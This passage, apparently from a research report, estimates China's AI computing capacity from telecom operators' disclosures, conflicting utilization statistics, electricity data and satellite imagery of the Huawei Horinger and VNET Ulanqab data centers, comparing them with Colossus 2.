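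Fake clusters reduce the size of the largest model China can train more than they reduce its total training compute. Ten sites with a thousand chips each can still train ten smaller models or answer users' requests. Estimating how many frontier models China could train at once requires the number of true clusters, but the official count of 42 doesn't distinguish them from fake ones.

Company descriptions also leave open whether scattered hardware can be used to train a single model. China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) lists four clusters of 10,000 chips each that combine different types of chip and allow "integrated resource scheduling". Such a system can assign jobs to any free chip without being able to train one model on all of them. Mixing chips makes joint training harder because the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones.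 China Unicom's *2026 Interim Results Announcement* (2026) reports that the company trains models across regions on mixed chips, which would make some scattered hardware usable for a single model, but it doesn't give the size of the models or how much distance slows training.

### Who builds, and why

China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, which are listed companies under central government control, are among the program's largest investors. Cities and provinces build centers through their own investment companies. Other firms controlled by the central government also have sites in the hubs, but often for purposes other than AI. Hanso lists three of the largest state banks as investors in the Horinger cluster in Inner Mongolia, where their machines presumably handle accounts and payments.

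Private companies were spending more even in 2024. Caijing expected Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu to invest more than 130 billion yuan that year, while the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom planned to spend 84.5 billion on computing. The private total leaves out ByteDance and Huawei, which are not listed and had not disclosed their spending, but it includes some investment unrelated to AI. Direct investment in all eight hubs had reached 43.5 billion yuan by June 2024, more than two years after the program's launch, which was less than the 47.5 billion China Mobile alone planned to spend on computing in 2024.

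Local officials have reasons to build whether or not customers exist. Several provinces put senior officials in charge of their hubs, and those officials get personal credit if the hubs succeed. A new center counts as investment as soon as construction begins, but a lack of customers may not become obvious for years. Hanso cites reporting by MIT Technology Review that some officials gamed the system to obtain subsidies and that struggling real-estate investors put their money into data centers. Under these conditions, a high planned capacity helps win approval and funding, and nobody loses much if it is never built.

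The telecom operators need a new source of growth. China Mobile's communications revenue fell 5.7 percent in the first half of 2026, while its AI computing revenue rose 130 percent, according to its *2026 Interim Results* (2026). By reporting large capacity figures, the company shows investors that it has a future beyond phone contracts and shows the government that it is carrying out national policy.

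China Unicom's figures suggest how targets can influence reporting. *China Unicom announces big AI computing strategy* (Ma, 2025) reports that the company aimed for 45 EFLOPS by the end of 2025. The company later reported exactly 45 EFLOPS for that date. Half a year later it reported "over 45", although its investment in computing had risen by more than 80 percent from a year earlier. The new chips may not have arrived yet, or the company may have reported meeting its target before it had installed the hardware.

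Some owners have reasons to disclose less. China Telecom is under American sanctions, and C4ADS recommends adding it and its provincial subsidiaries to the list of companies that need a license to receive American technology. A company in that position has little to gain from publishing a list of its Nvidia chips. In their results, the operators report capacity in EFLOPS, which doesn't show the brand of chip.

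### What the telecom operators have

The operators' figures are the best evidence on state-owned AI capacity. The companies publish them every six months and could face legal trouble for misleading investors. But the capacity totals appear in the chairmen's statements, not the financial accounts, and each company defines them differently.

| Company | End of 2025 (EFLOPS) | June 2026 (EFLOPS) | Basis |
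|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 92.5 | 112.7 | FP16, includes rented capacity |
| China Telecom | 46.0 (implied) | 70.8 | Own capacity, format not stated |
| China Unicom | 45 | over 45 | Format not stated |
| Sum | 183.5 | 228.5 | |
| National total | 1,590 | 2,185 | FP16 |
| Operators' share | 11.5% | 10.5% | |

The end-of-2025 figures for China Mobile and China Unicom come from their earlier results. China Telecom's is its June figure minus the 24.8 EFLOPS it added in the first half of 2026. The national total grew by 595 EFLOPS in that half-year, and the three companies contributed about 45 of those, or less than 8 percent. Their combined 228.5 EFLOPS equal about 231,000 H100e.

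China Telecom's total is probably in FP16 as well. People's Posts and Telecommunications News reports that the company gained 2 EFLOPS by adding 300 servers to its center in Wuhan. With eight chips per server, that is about 830 trillion operations per second per chip, close to the FP16 speed of an Ascend 910C. If the whole total were in FP32, the company would have several times as much capacity as the table shows.

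The choice of definition matters more. China Telecom also gives a total of 118.8 EFLOPS that includes capacity it can reach through its scheduling platform, which sends customers' jobs to free machines in different places. Using this figure would raise the operators' sum to 276.5 EFLOPS, or 12.7 percent of the national total. But the extra 48 EFLOPS belong to other companies, which may report them too. China Mobile's rented capacity could also be counted twice, because the owner of the chips might include them in its own total. A Shanghai platform listed more than 18 EFLOPS from 15 providers in 2025, and adding that to the providers' own figures would count those chips twice.

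Totals for the same company can also differ by date. The Star's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026) reports that China Mobile presented a figure of more than 107 EFLOPS at a conference in July 2026. The company's results, published in August, give 112.7 EFLOPS for June, so the conference figure was probably a few months old.

Revenue provides a rough check on whether this capacity is in use. China Mobile earned 5.3 billion yuan from AI computing services in the first half of 2026. Its capacity averaged about 103 EFLOPS, or 104,000 H100e, which comes to 450 million H100e-hours over six months. The company therefore earned about 12 yuan, or $1.75, per H100e-hour. If comparable chips rent for much more, some of the capacity must be idle, used for the company's own work or overstated. The revenue may also include services other than chip rental, which would weaken this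 check.

The operators' electrical capacity is a misleading guide to their AI hardware. China Telecom reports nearly 8 GW, but its own AI chips would need only about 0.14 GW at 2 kilowatts per H100e. China Unicom has 1.15 million standard cabinets, or 2.9 GW, and its AI chips would need about 0.09 GW. China Daily reports that China Mobile has contracts for more than 7 GW of AI data centers, some of which may not be built yet. Most of this capacity must be empty or hold ordinary servers or customers' equipment. Some customers may be AI companies, whose chips would not appear in the operators' totals.

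### Where model developers get their compute

Leading Chinese model developers mostly use their own sites, such as Alibaba's in Zhangjiakou, or rent from private landlords such as Heying Data. Hanso lists Tencent as an investor in Ningxia and Guizhou, and ByteDance in Wuhu and Guangdong. Because these companies build in the program's hubs, a hub's capacity is not all state-owned.

Hanso argues that the program supports both training and inference at DeepSeek, citing an announcement that DeepSeek's model had gone online in the Wuhu cluster. That announcement concerns running a finished model and doesn't show where DeepSeek trained it. The telecom operators also train their own models, but Jiutian 35B, which China Mobile promoted in July 2026, is a lightweight model, and such models generally take less compute to train than the largest ones.

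One private project could soon exceed the capacity of any state operator. If the 160,000 Huawei chips that DeepSeek plans to install in Ulanqab are as fast as Ascend 910Cs, they will provide about 120 EFLOPS, more than China Mobile reported for its entire network in June 2026.

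## Reports of idle capacity and official utilization rates

Press reports and official statistics seem to contradict each other on how much of China's computing capacity is in use. A July 2025 Reuters report, carried by Malay Mail (2025), quotes four unnamed sources who put utilization at local government-backed data centers at around 20 to 30 percent. The industry ministry published a national rate of 71.4 percent for June 2026. If both figures measured the same thing, using the official rate would make an estimate of China's working compute 2.4 to 3.6 times as large as using the sources' range.

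Reports of idle capacity and the official utilization rate measure different things, but Xinhua's English report obscures this by calling the 71.4 percent figure an "overall utilization rate". In the agency's Chinese report, *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026), Zhou and Tang use a term that means rack occupancy, the share of installed racks that hold servers. The technology site IT Home uses the same term in *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). The rate covers all kinds of data centers, and a rack counts as occupied even if its servers are always idle.

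Both figures could therefore be right. If 71.4 percent of racks hold servers and those servers work 30 percent of the time, about 21 percent of the capacity is in use. In the commentary *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (2026), Guo Jin, a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, writes that most clusters of ten thousand chips or more have filled over 70 percent of their racks, but that their servers are only 25 to 40 percent utilized.

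### What "utilization" can mean

Chinese sources use "utilization" for at least four quantities.

| Measure | What it compares | A reported value |
|---|---|---|
| Rack occupancy | Racks that hold servers with all installed racks | 71.4% (all computing facilities, June 2026) |
| Rented share | Capacity under contract with capacity on offer | 70 to 80% (leading projects, let in advance) |
| Hours in use | Chip-hours used with chip-hours available | 36.8% (AI centers, 2025) |
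| Speed relative to peak | Speed while working with rated speed | 60% (average for AI centers) |

The rented share comes from Guo Jin. The figure for hours in use comes from CAICT, as quoted in *全国500座智算中心* (2026) by the commentary account Saige Dadao. The speed figure comes from Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud. Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) quotes his remarks at an industry conference in Shanghai.

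Suppose a center has space for 10,000 chips, fills 70 percent of it, and rents out 80 percent of the installed chips. Customers run the rented chips 60 percent of the time, at 40 percent of peak speed. The operator can truthfully advertise a utilization rate of 80 percent, while the center performs about 13 percent of the computation that 10,000 chips could do running constantly at peak speed. At an industry meeting in November 2026, Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, said the industry should judge centers by effective use, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). His reason was that a rented chip may not be doing useful work.

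Hours in use are also hard to define. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports the share of time in which at least one program was running on a chip. A chip that spends most of a training run waiting for data from other chips can therefore register as almost fully busy.

An analyst using these rates can easily deduct twice for chips running below full speed. Zhang of Tencent Cloud said that chips in Chinese AI centers average less than 30 percent utilization. He multiplied an efficiency of 0.6, for how fast the chips run, by a load of 0.5, for how fully their owners load them, so the 30 percent already includes that deduction. If an analyst treats it as the share of hours the chips are in use and multiplies it by a typical 40 percent of peak speed, the result is 12 percent of rated capacity. Multiplying only the load factor by 40 percent gives 20 percent.

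CAICT's 36.8 percent is not directly comparable to Zhang's 30 percent, because CAICT counts only chip-hours, while Zhang's figure also accounts for how efficiently the chips run. If CAICT's chips also ran at 60 percent efficiency, the comparable figure would be 22 percent. Huxiu nevertheless treats these two figures and a 30 percent estimate from Inspur's research institute as independent sources that confirm one another. Guo Jin makes a weaker comparison, between the 63 percent of Chinese AI capacity that is idle and a 1 percent vacancy rate in North American data centers. The vacancy rate measures unrented space, and American customers can also leave rented chips idle.

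### Where the low figures come from

The best-known account, a March 2025 MIT Technology Review article, reported that up to 80 percent of China's newly built computing resources were unused. The magazine interviewed people in the industry but took this figure from two Chinese news outlets. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) criticizes a report by the bank JPMorgan for citing an estimate that as many as 80 percent of Chinese data centers may be idle. Guancha objects that data centers include ordinary hosting, cloud and supercomputing sites as well as AI centers. If JPMorgan's figure has the same origin, it extends a claim about new capacity to all data centers.

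The main accounts rest on very different amounts of evidence.

| Account | Share in use | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| MIT Technology Review, March 2025 | As little as 20% of new capacity | Two Chinese outlets, no list of sites |
| Reuters, in Malay Mail, July 2025 | 20 to 30% | Four unnamed sources, no sites named |
| TMTPost, in ChinaTalk | 32% of chip-hours, first half of 2024 | Total equal to about 390,000 chips |
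| CAICT, in Saige Dadao | 36.8% of chip-hours, 2025 | Total equal to about 434,000 chips |
| Inspur, in Saige Dadao | About 30% | Method not given |
| Science and Technology Daily, in ChinaTalk | Under 30% of installed servers | One center |

Reports of idle capacity often cite the Science and Technology Daily center, where servers fill less than half of the racks. According to Guancha, it has about 1,000 chips, which would make up 0.06 percent of the official national capacity at the end of 2025 even if they were all H100s. Saige Dadao describes another western site with overall utilization below 50 percent and a new hall, built for 100,000 Chinese chips, where less than 20 percent of the racks are filled. It calls that site typical of local computing parks but gives no sample to support this.

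Reuters' utilization figure of 20 to 30 percent has a similar weakness. It comes from four people, who can have known only a small share of China's computing centers. Chen Yili, an engineer at CAICT, said in June 2025 that the ministry had licensed at least 7,000 of them. The four people also did not specify which kind of utilization they meant. Reuters' review of government procurement documents is better evidence of a glut because the documents record what buyers did. The review found 11 canceled data-center projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the following 18 months.

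The two sets of chip-hour totals come closest to a real measurement. TMTPost, a Chinese technology publication, estimated that AI centers supplied 1.7 billion chip-hours in the first half of 2024 and that customers used 560 million of them. CAICT's totals for 2025 are 3.8 billion supplied and 1.4 billion used. The 2025 supply equals about 434,000 chips available all year (3.8 billion chip-hours divided by 8,760 hours).

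That is far too few chips to be the whole country's. Caijing estimated, according to ChinaTalk, that China added a million AI chips in 2024 alone. Official capacity averaged roughly 950,000 H100e over 2025, and because most Chinese chips are slower than an H100, the actual number of chips must have been higher. CAICT probably left out most of the chips that large internet companies run for themselves, or counted only hours offered to outside customers. Its 36.8 percent would then describe the part of the market where chips are most likely to be idle.

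The national utilization rate could be about twice CAICT's figure of 36.8 percent without contradicting anything CAICT reported. A rough calculation applies that figure to the 434,000 surveyed chips and assumes that all other capacity was in use 80 percent of the time. The national average would then be about 60 percent if the surveyed chips were as fast as H100s, and about 72 percent if they averaged 0.4 H100e each.

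Public cloud services need spare capacity for busy hours, so full use is not a suitable benchmark for them. TMTPost gives 40 to 60 percent as a reasonable rate, and 36.8 percent is slightly below that range.

An even lower figure, under 5 percent, measures how much companies use the ordinary processors in servers they own, not AI chips. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) attributes it to the State Information Center, a government research body. The article cites the figure alongside warnings of a glut of AI data centers, so a reader could easily mistake it for the utilization rate of those centers.

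Some of the people who supply these utilization figures have an interest in them. ChinaTalk reports that Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud have urged government departments to provide more computing through cloud services, arguing that this would raise utilization. Tencent Cloud sells the same kind of service, and low figures for other operators' data centers help all three companies. Alibaba also has an interest in the claim by its chief executive, Wu Yongming, that hardly a single chip in Alibaba Cloud's servers is idle, so investors have reason to treat it cautiously.

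### Why chips stand idle

Much of the idle capacity dates from a rush to build. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news site, reports that companies announced more than 500 data-center projects between late 2023 and early 2024, while racing to stockpile chips after the release of GPT-4. Many of them had no experience with computing. Li (2026), in *囤卡三年*, describes makers of toys, dyes and kitchen stoves that entered the business. The share price of Hongbo, a printer of lottery tickets, rose almost 600 percent in 2023 after the company set up a computing subsidiary. In the first half of 2026 its computing revenue fell 91 percent, and the subsidiary's debts exceeded its assets. Local governments, whose officials gain from construction whether or not customers come, also built data centers. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors expected the state and state-owned companies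 to be the buyers.

Some capacity also sits idle because customers don't want the chips installed there. Li puts average use at 10 to 22 percent in new clusters of Chinese chips in smaller cities. Customers hesitate to rent these chips because adapting software written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, is slow and may fail. Sources disagree about whether this applies to Huawei. Caijing wrote in late 2024 that Chinese chips were "usable" but not yet "good to use". Guo Jin found in October 2026 that centers with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips were full, while those with less-known brands mostly stood idle. Huawei's software may have improved in those two years. The clusters in Li's figure may also use other brands, or be idle because of their location.

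The most common explanation for idle capacity is location. The East Data, West Computing program aimed for a delay of no more than 20 milliseconds between data centers and users by 2025, but the project manager quoted by Reuters said many western sites had missed this target. Guo Jin mentions delays of up to 100 milliseconds between some regions and Shanghai. Such a delay is too long for a self-driving car but hardly matters for training, so distance alone would not stop a company from training at a western center with good, well-connected chips.

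Regional figures suggest that location can explain only part of the reported idle capacity. IT Home reports that, by the ministry's count, western China had 32.6 percent of the country's AI capacity in June 2026. Guo Jin cites market estimates that the west accounts for 11 percent of demand. If total demand equaled total capacity and no work could move between regions, the western surplus would be about 22 percent of national capacity, or about a third of the 63 percent that Guo counts as idle. This calculation overstates the surplus because some work does move west.

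Demand has also changed since the boom. Many companies that planned to develop their own large models in 2023 gave up. TMTPost reported that only about 10 percent of China's 188 officially approved models were still in training by October 2024, although ChinaTalk warns that the article gives no source for this figure. Inference demand grew quickly but did not suit the same facilities. Zheng explained that training needs large clusters, whereas inference needs many small allocations of chips and leaves chips idle outside peak hours. He added that computing has no off-peak pricing to shift work into those hours.

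Some of these causes are easier to fix than others. A cluster that lost its customer can quickly take on another, but one built from obscure chips needs months of software work, and a thousand chips in a remote county will never train a frontier model.

### The plan to sell surplus capacity

The government's main remedy is to connect the scattered centers and sell their spare capacity through one system. In May 2025 the industry ministry published a plan for linking public computing resources regardless of their owner or technology. *China unveils plan for unified computing power network* (Gong, 2025) reports that the plan called for common standards and identification systems by 2026, as well as faster data transfer between centers. Two months later Reuters reported that the ministry and the three state telecom operators were working on a national cloud service to sell the surplus. Chen's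 presentation gave 2028 as the target for connecting public computing across the country.

The NDRC tried to stop the surplus from growing. Reuters reports that it began a nationwide assessment in early 2025, applied stricter scrutiny to projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. It also planned to require developers to show a contract with a buyer and a minimum utilization rate.

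The network has grown since then. TMTPost's *截至7月底中国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (2026) quotes a National Data Administration official who gave the same July 2026 figures as the unsigned 0dev post, including that about 60 percent of national AI capacity was on the monitoring and scheduling platform. According to Guo Jin, a related network has connected 578 computing resource pools in all 31 provinces. A Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore describes a larger scheme that would also include the power grid and could cost at least five trillion yuan. It is unclear how that network would work alongside private companies' data centers.

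Like China Telecom's mixed clusters, such a network can assign a job to any free chip but is much less useful for training one large model. Many centers mix Nvidia and Chinese chips, and Guo Jin notes that computing efficiency drops sharply when chips of different makes work together. Chen said users would not need to know which chips they were using. That may be achievable for inference, where each request needs only a few chips.

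The platform could also settle the dispute over utilization. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, said in July 2026 that a live database available to the National Data Administration covered 70 percent of the country's computing resources and showed each center's operating status. The administration may therefore already be able to calculate how many hours China's chips run. The only national rate the ministry has published is for rack occupancy, and Xinhuanet's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026), which covers the September figures, does not update it.

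### Is there still a glut in late 2026?

Recent articles still describe a glut, but their numbers are mostly old. Saige Dadao in September and Guo Jin in October 2026 both rely on CAICT's utilization rate for 2025. Newer prices and company statements point to a shortage of good chips and a surplus of poor ones.

Computing prices have moved in opposite directions. Li reports that the monthly rent for some low-end machines has fallen from 30,000 yuan to less than 6,000, and the rent for an H100 from more than $7 an hour in early 2024 to about $3.40. Economic Daily's *一场席卷产业链的供需博弈* (2026) reports that Tencent Cloud, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu's cloud service have all raised computing prices this year, some by more than 30 percent. The large cloud companies could not have raised prices in a general glut. Guo Jin adds that some high-end chips are worth 70 percent of their original price after five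 years of depreciation.

The H100's lower rent is weak evidence of idleness, because a four-year-old chip loses value as faster ones appear, and its owner may keep it fully rented at the lower price. The rent does allow a rough estimate of China Mobile's utilization. The company earned about $1.75 per H100e-hour of capacity in early 2026, so if it could charge $3.40, customers paid for about half of the available hours. The true share could be considerably higher, because much of its capacity probably consists of Ascend chips, which may rent for less.

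The number of tokens that Chinese AI services process each day rose from about 100 billion in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026, according to Huxiu. Xie Rendong of Tencent's financial cloud business told the November meeting that demand for computing was growing three times as fast as supply. Xie sells computing, so he has an interest in reporting a shortage, but Liang (2026) also describes one in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, an article for the Taiwanese trade newspaper Digitimes. Liang reports that rising token use has caused shortages of advanced capacity, while incompatible software and poor scheduling leave weaker chips underused.

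Guo Jin's frequently cited estimate of a shortage of about 17 percent compares China's 2,185 EFLOPS in June with 2,576.5 EFLOPS of estimated demand for 2026. This comparison is mistaken because the 2,576.5 figure is a forecast of China's capacity by IDC and Inspur, as Zhao (2026) reports in *《2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告》发布*. The official total had already passed that figure by September.

China can be short of compute while many centers sit idle, because the idle centers tend to be small. Saige Dadao claims that more than half of China's 500 or so AI centers are largely empty. If 250 of them stood completely idle and each had 1,000 Ascend 910B chips, they would hold about 95 EFLOPS, or 4 percent of official capacity in June 2026. The idle share would be higher if the sites were larger, and much higher if the 25 to 40 percent utilization that Guo Jin reports for clusters of ten thousand chips is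 representative. Spending also suggests that local centers are a minor part of the total. Reuters counted 24.7 billion yuan of state investment in computing data centers in 2024, less than a fifth of what Caijing expected Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu to invest.

National utilization has therefore probably risen since 2024, when demand for both training and inference was weak. Technical experts quoted by Caijing expected this weakness to end by mid-2025. They seem to have been roughly right about advanced chips but wrong about less advanced ones.

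### An electricity check

Electricity data offer a way to estimate utilization that doesn't rely on opinions about the market. Global Times reports that China had 13.73 million standard racks at the end of 2025, which could supply 34.3 GW to equipment at their nominal rating. Official figures put data centers' electricity use that year at 170 TWh. At a PUE of 1.34, that is an average IT power of 14.5 GW, or 42 percent of the racks' capacity.

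This result fits the official occupancy rate fairly well. If 71.4 percent of the racks held servers, those racks drew 59 percent of their nominal power on average. If an idle server draws a fifth of full power and a working one draws 70 to 100 percent, the servers were working between 49 and 78 percent of the time.

The result is harder to reconcile with utilization of 20 to 30 percent across all data centers. With the same occupancy and idle draw, servers with such low utilization would have used 26 to 31 percent of nominal capacity, or 9 to 11 GW instead of 14.5 GW, even if they ran at full power whenever they were working.

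The check has several weaknesses, some of which bias the result in opposite directions. It divides a full year's electricity use by the number of racks at the end of the year. *绿色算力发展研究报告：2026年我国日均词元调用量约140万亿* (Wen, 2026) cites a CAICT report that data-center electricity use grew by about 30 percent in 2025. If growth was steady, the draw at the end of the year was about 14 percent above the year's average, which would raise the result to 48 percent. The check also uses a PUE of 1.34, which is the figure for very large facilities. Smaller ones lose more power to cooling, and a PUE of 1.48 would lower the result to 38 percent.

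A larger problem is that the rack count and the electricity figure may cover different facilities. The 170 TWh may include small server rooms and telecom sites that the rack count leaves out. Rystad's narrower estimate of 122 TWh lowers the result to 30 percent, which the low claims could explain. Operators may also have reported physical cabinets without converting them to standard racks, as Qingyang may have done. Capacity would then be far more than 34 GW, and a smaller share of it would be in use.

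Even with perfect data, this check would show almost nothing about whether the AI centers were as idle as Reuters' sources believed. Official AI capacity averaged about 950,000 H100e in 2025, which would draw 1.9 GW at full load. If those chips worked 70 percent of the time instead of 30 percent, average IT power would rise by only 0.6 GW, and the 42 percent figure would change by less than two percentage points.

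### Idle chips as a reserve

Idle capacity reduces the amount of training China does now, but it could be used for training later. How much of it to count in an estimate of next year's training depends on why the chips are idle.

In June 2026, 28.6 percent of racks stood empty. These racks contain no compute, but they are a reserve of space and perhaps of grid connections. If the same share of a 34 GW stock were empty, those racks could hold 9.8 GW of equipment at their nominal rating, enough for about 4.9 million H100e at 2 kilowatts each. China does not have that many chips waiting to be installed, which is further evidence that chips limit its compute more than buildings do.

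Installed chips are a more immediate reserve. Calculations from CAICT's figures suggest that 28 to 63 percent of chip-hours went unused in 2025. At the same rates, an average of 0.7 to 1.7 million H100e would be idle in the stock of September 2026. Some of this idle capacity is normal, because operators keep chips free for the evening peak in user requests. Those chips can do other work at night, but only work that can stop when users return.

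Small and scattered clusters cannot join a large training run, but they could still support one indirectly. If a company moves its inference to idle Huawei chips, it can free its better-connected Nvidia chips for training. Total training compute would then rise even with no new chips and no large training cluster at the newly busy sites. This requires software that runs well on the weaker chips and data centers close enough to their users. Many of those chips were idle because these two conditions were not met.

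Idle capacity would concern inspectors checking a limit on training, because a government could comply for months while keeping a large connected cluster idle, then train on it at short notice. A low utilization rate would reassure them about past compliance, but they would still need to know where the idle chips were and how they were connected.

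## Satellite images of individual data centers

Satellite images can help locate large AI data centers, date their construction and roughly estimate their power capacity without the cooperation of the companies that run them. Epoch AI's estimates for three Chinese sites, in Inner Mongolia and Hebei, add up to about 236,000 H100e, or 9 percent of the official national total. The images show buildings and cooling equipment but not the chips inside, so estimates of the number of chips depend on assumptions about what the owner installed.

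### From an image to a number of chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts recognize an AI data center. They look for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which in China is often inside a building of its own. The estimate then takes five steps:

1. Date the construction. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and finish a roof.
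2. Measure the cooling equipment. In commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, analysts can identify the type of cooling unit and count the fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products converts these features into cooling capacity.
3. Infer IT power. Computing equipment turns almost all its electricity into heat, so cooling capacity is close to IT power. Epoch AI divides it by a small overhead because power supplies and lighting also give off heat.
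4. Choose the likely chip. If the owner hasn't disclosed it, the analysts assume the chips that the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.
5. Convert to H100e. Dividing IT power by the power needed per chip, overhead included, gives the number of chips, which the analysts then convert by rated speed.

For one Google building in Nebraska, the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from seven cooling towers with two fans each. The water flow in a permit document corresponds to about 212 MW.

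Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. Its model was almost exactly right in the two cases where the analysts obtained the true cooling capacity. Where they had another reference value, such as an estimate based on a chip count, the model's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of that value. Errors at new sites are probably larger, because the analysts had already adjusted the model to fit the reference data.

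Mistaking one kind of cooling unit for another can cause a much larger error. The model gave an impossible 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because the analysts had misidentified air-cooled condensers as cooling towers. The factor of 1.4 also applies only to power, and a wrong guess about the chips adds a separate error to the H100e figure.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye count only the West and South zones as AI facilities because the North zone has far fewer cooling towers. Modern AI servers tend to pack more than ten times as much power into the same space as the industry average, so they need more cooling.

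Builders began clearing the land in October 2023. Epoch AI looked for signs that each finished building was operating, such as colored "ghosts" around the cooling fans. A satellite camera records different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a moving fan blade appears in a different place in each color.

| Building | Signs of operation | Operating by | IT power added (MW) | H100e added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
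| 1 (West) | Moving fans, later water vapor above the cooling towers | June 2025 | 42 | 19,000 |
| 4 (South) | Moving fans, parked cars | May 2026 | 45 | 22,000 |
| 5 (South) | Moving fans | August 2026 | 83 | 40,000 |
| 2 (West) | None yet | December 2026 (projected) | 46 | 23,000 |

The site's IT power therefore rose from 42 MW in June 2025 to 87 MW in May 2026 and 170 MW in August 2026. The August figure corresponds to an estimated 81,000 H100e. The dates depend on when a satellite took a usable picture. Building 5, which holds half of the site's compute, was unfinished on 12 May and running by 18 August, so it could have opened at almost any time in between.

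Moving fans and water vapor are good evidence that equipment inside is producing heat, but they don't show how many servers are working or whether those servers are training models. Huawei's documents describe servers designed mainly for training and running large models. This supports treating the site as an AI facility but doesn't show how much of its computing goes to each use.

Cottier and Bye identified the chips from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming a four-month delay between sale and use. They estimated that there were 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. The 910Cs would be about a ninth of the 907,000 that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, which is plausible for one of its main sites. Their 90 percent range for the total is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e.

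### Where a local statistic enters the estimate

The 170 MW figure depends on reported rack occupancy as well as satellite images. Cottier and Bye estimate that the cooling equipment on the four AI buildings could support 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI multiplied each building's capacity by the reported rack occupancy of the Horinger New Area, so the table's figures for these buildings add up to 216 MW, or 76 percent of the 286 MW.

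Using this rate makes the estimate depend on the kind of local statistic that satellite images could otherwise help to check. The rate also covers a whole district, including data centers of state banks and other companies, so Huawei's own buildings may be fuller or emptier than the average. If every rack in the three operating buildings held servers, the same method would give about 107,000 H100e, or about 53,000 if half of them did.

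### VNET's campus at Ulanqab

VNET, a company that rents out data-center space, has a campus at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimates that four buildings there have 221 MW of IT power and hold 123,000 H100e, about 50% more than Horinger. It expects the campus to reach 700 MW and 388,000 H100e by September 2027.

The evidence that the Ulanqab campus is operating is weaker. The analysts saw fans turning at Horinger, but at Ulanqab they assumed each building opened three months after its structure was complete. They also do not mention discounting the Ulanqab estimate for empty racks. Applying Horinger's 76 percent would lower it to about 93,000 H100e and nearly close the gap between the two sites.

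The type of chip is also uncertain, and better images of the roof would not identify it. VNET has said that the campus is oriented toward large language models and handles training work, but its tenant's identity is a guess. Epoch AI names ByteDance as a possibility and assumes that all the chips are Ascend 910Cs. The same 221 MW could run 316,000 H100e if the chips were Nvidia B200s, at about 0.7 kilowatts per H100e, but only 42,000 if they were H20s, at 5.3 kilowatts.

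Local electricity data allow a rough check on the power estimate. At 70 percent load and a PUE of 1.4, the campus would draw about 217 MW, a little under a quarter of the average draw of Ulanqab's internet data services in the first half of 2026. That share is plausible, but a share half as large would be plausible too.

### Power per H100e

The table below shows each site's IT power divided by its compute. It also includes Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, in Hebei, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) describes.

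| Site | IT power (MW) | H100e | Kilowatts per H100e | Chips assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.85 | Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| VNET Ulanqab | 221 | 123,000 | 1.8 | Ascend 910C |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 2.1 | Ascend 910C, some 910B |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 | 32,000 | 5.3 | Nvidia H20 |

Horinger needs about 17 percent more power per H100e than Ulanqab, although the two are supposed to use nearly the same chips. The figures imply that Epoch AI allowed about 1.6 kilowatts per 910C at Horinger and 1.4 at Ulanqab. The servers are the most likely reason. According to Huawei's documents, Horinger has "hypernodes", systems that join many chips closely, and the optical links in Huawei's 384-chip version use a lot of power. Empty racks don't explain the difference, because the 170 MW already excludes them. The older 910Bs in Building 1 explain very little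 of it, since Buildings 4 and 5 contain only 910Cs and still need almost 2.1 kilowatts per H100e.

The images help to estimate power, but the compute estimates depend on which chips and servers the analysts assumed. These ratios therefore don't measure efficiency, and they can't independently confirm that China's AI chips need about 2 kilowatts per H100e on average.

Horinger will probably use more power per H100e as it expands. Epoch AI expects Building 6 to open in early 2028 with Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips, adding 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, or 3.6 kilowatts per H100e. The projection assumes 76,000 chips after the discount for empty racks, so each chip counts as about half an H100, which is less than a 910C. This figure would not reflect better memory or networking.

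### The comparison with Colossus 2

Horinger has 18 percent of the IT power of the American site Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center, but only about 7 percent of its compute, because Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much compute from each megawatt. Building more data centers would help Huawei narrow the gap in power but not the gap in compute per megawatt.

Most of the uncertainty is on the Chinese side. SpaceX disclosed chip numbers and power for Colossus 2 in a stock-market filing, and the analysts used satellite images to confirm the expansion. Horinger's 90 percent range equals 3 to 13 percent of Colossus 2. Colossus 2 has also grown, and Epoch AI now lists it at 1.475 million H100e, which lowers Horinger's share to 5.5 percent.

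Comparing Colossus 2 with Horinger exaggerates the gap between the two countries. The national ratio is about seven to one by Epoch AI's figures, half the ratio between the two sites. Part of the difference comes from the choice of Chinese site, since Colossus 2 was only nine times as large as the Ulanqab campus on the same figures. The rest suggests that China's compute is less concentrated in its largest sites than US compute is.

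### From a few sites to a national total

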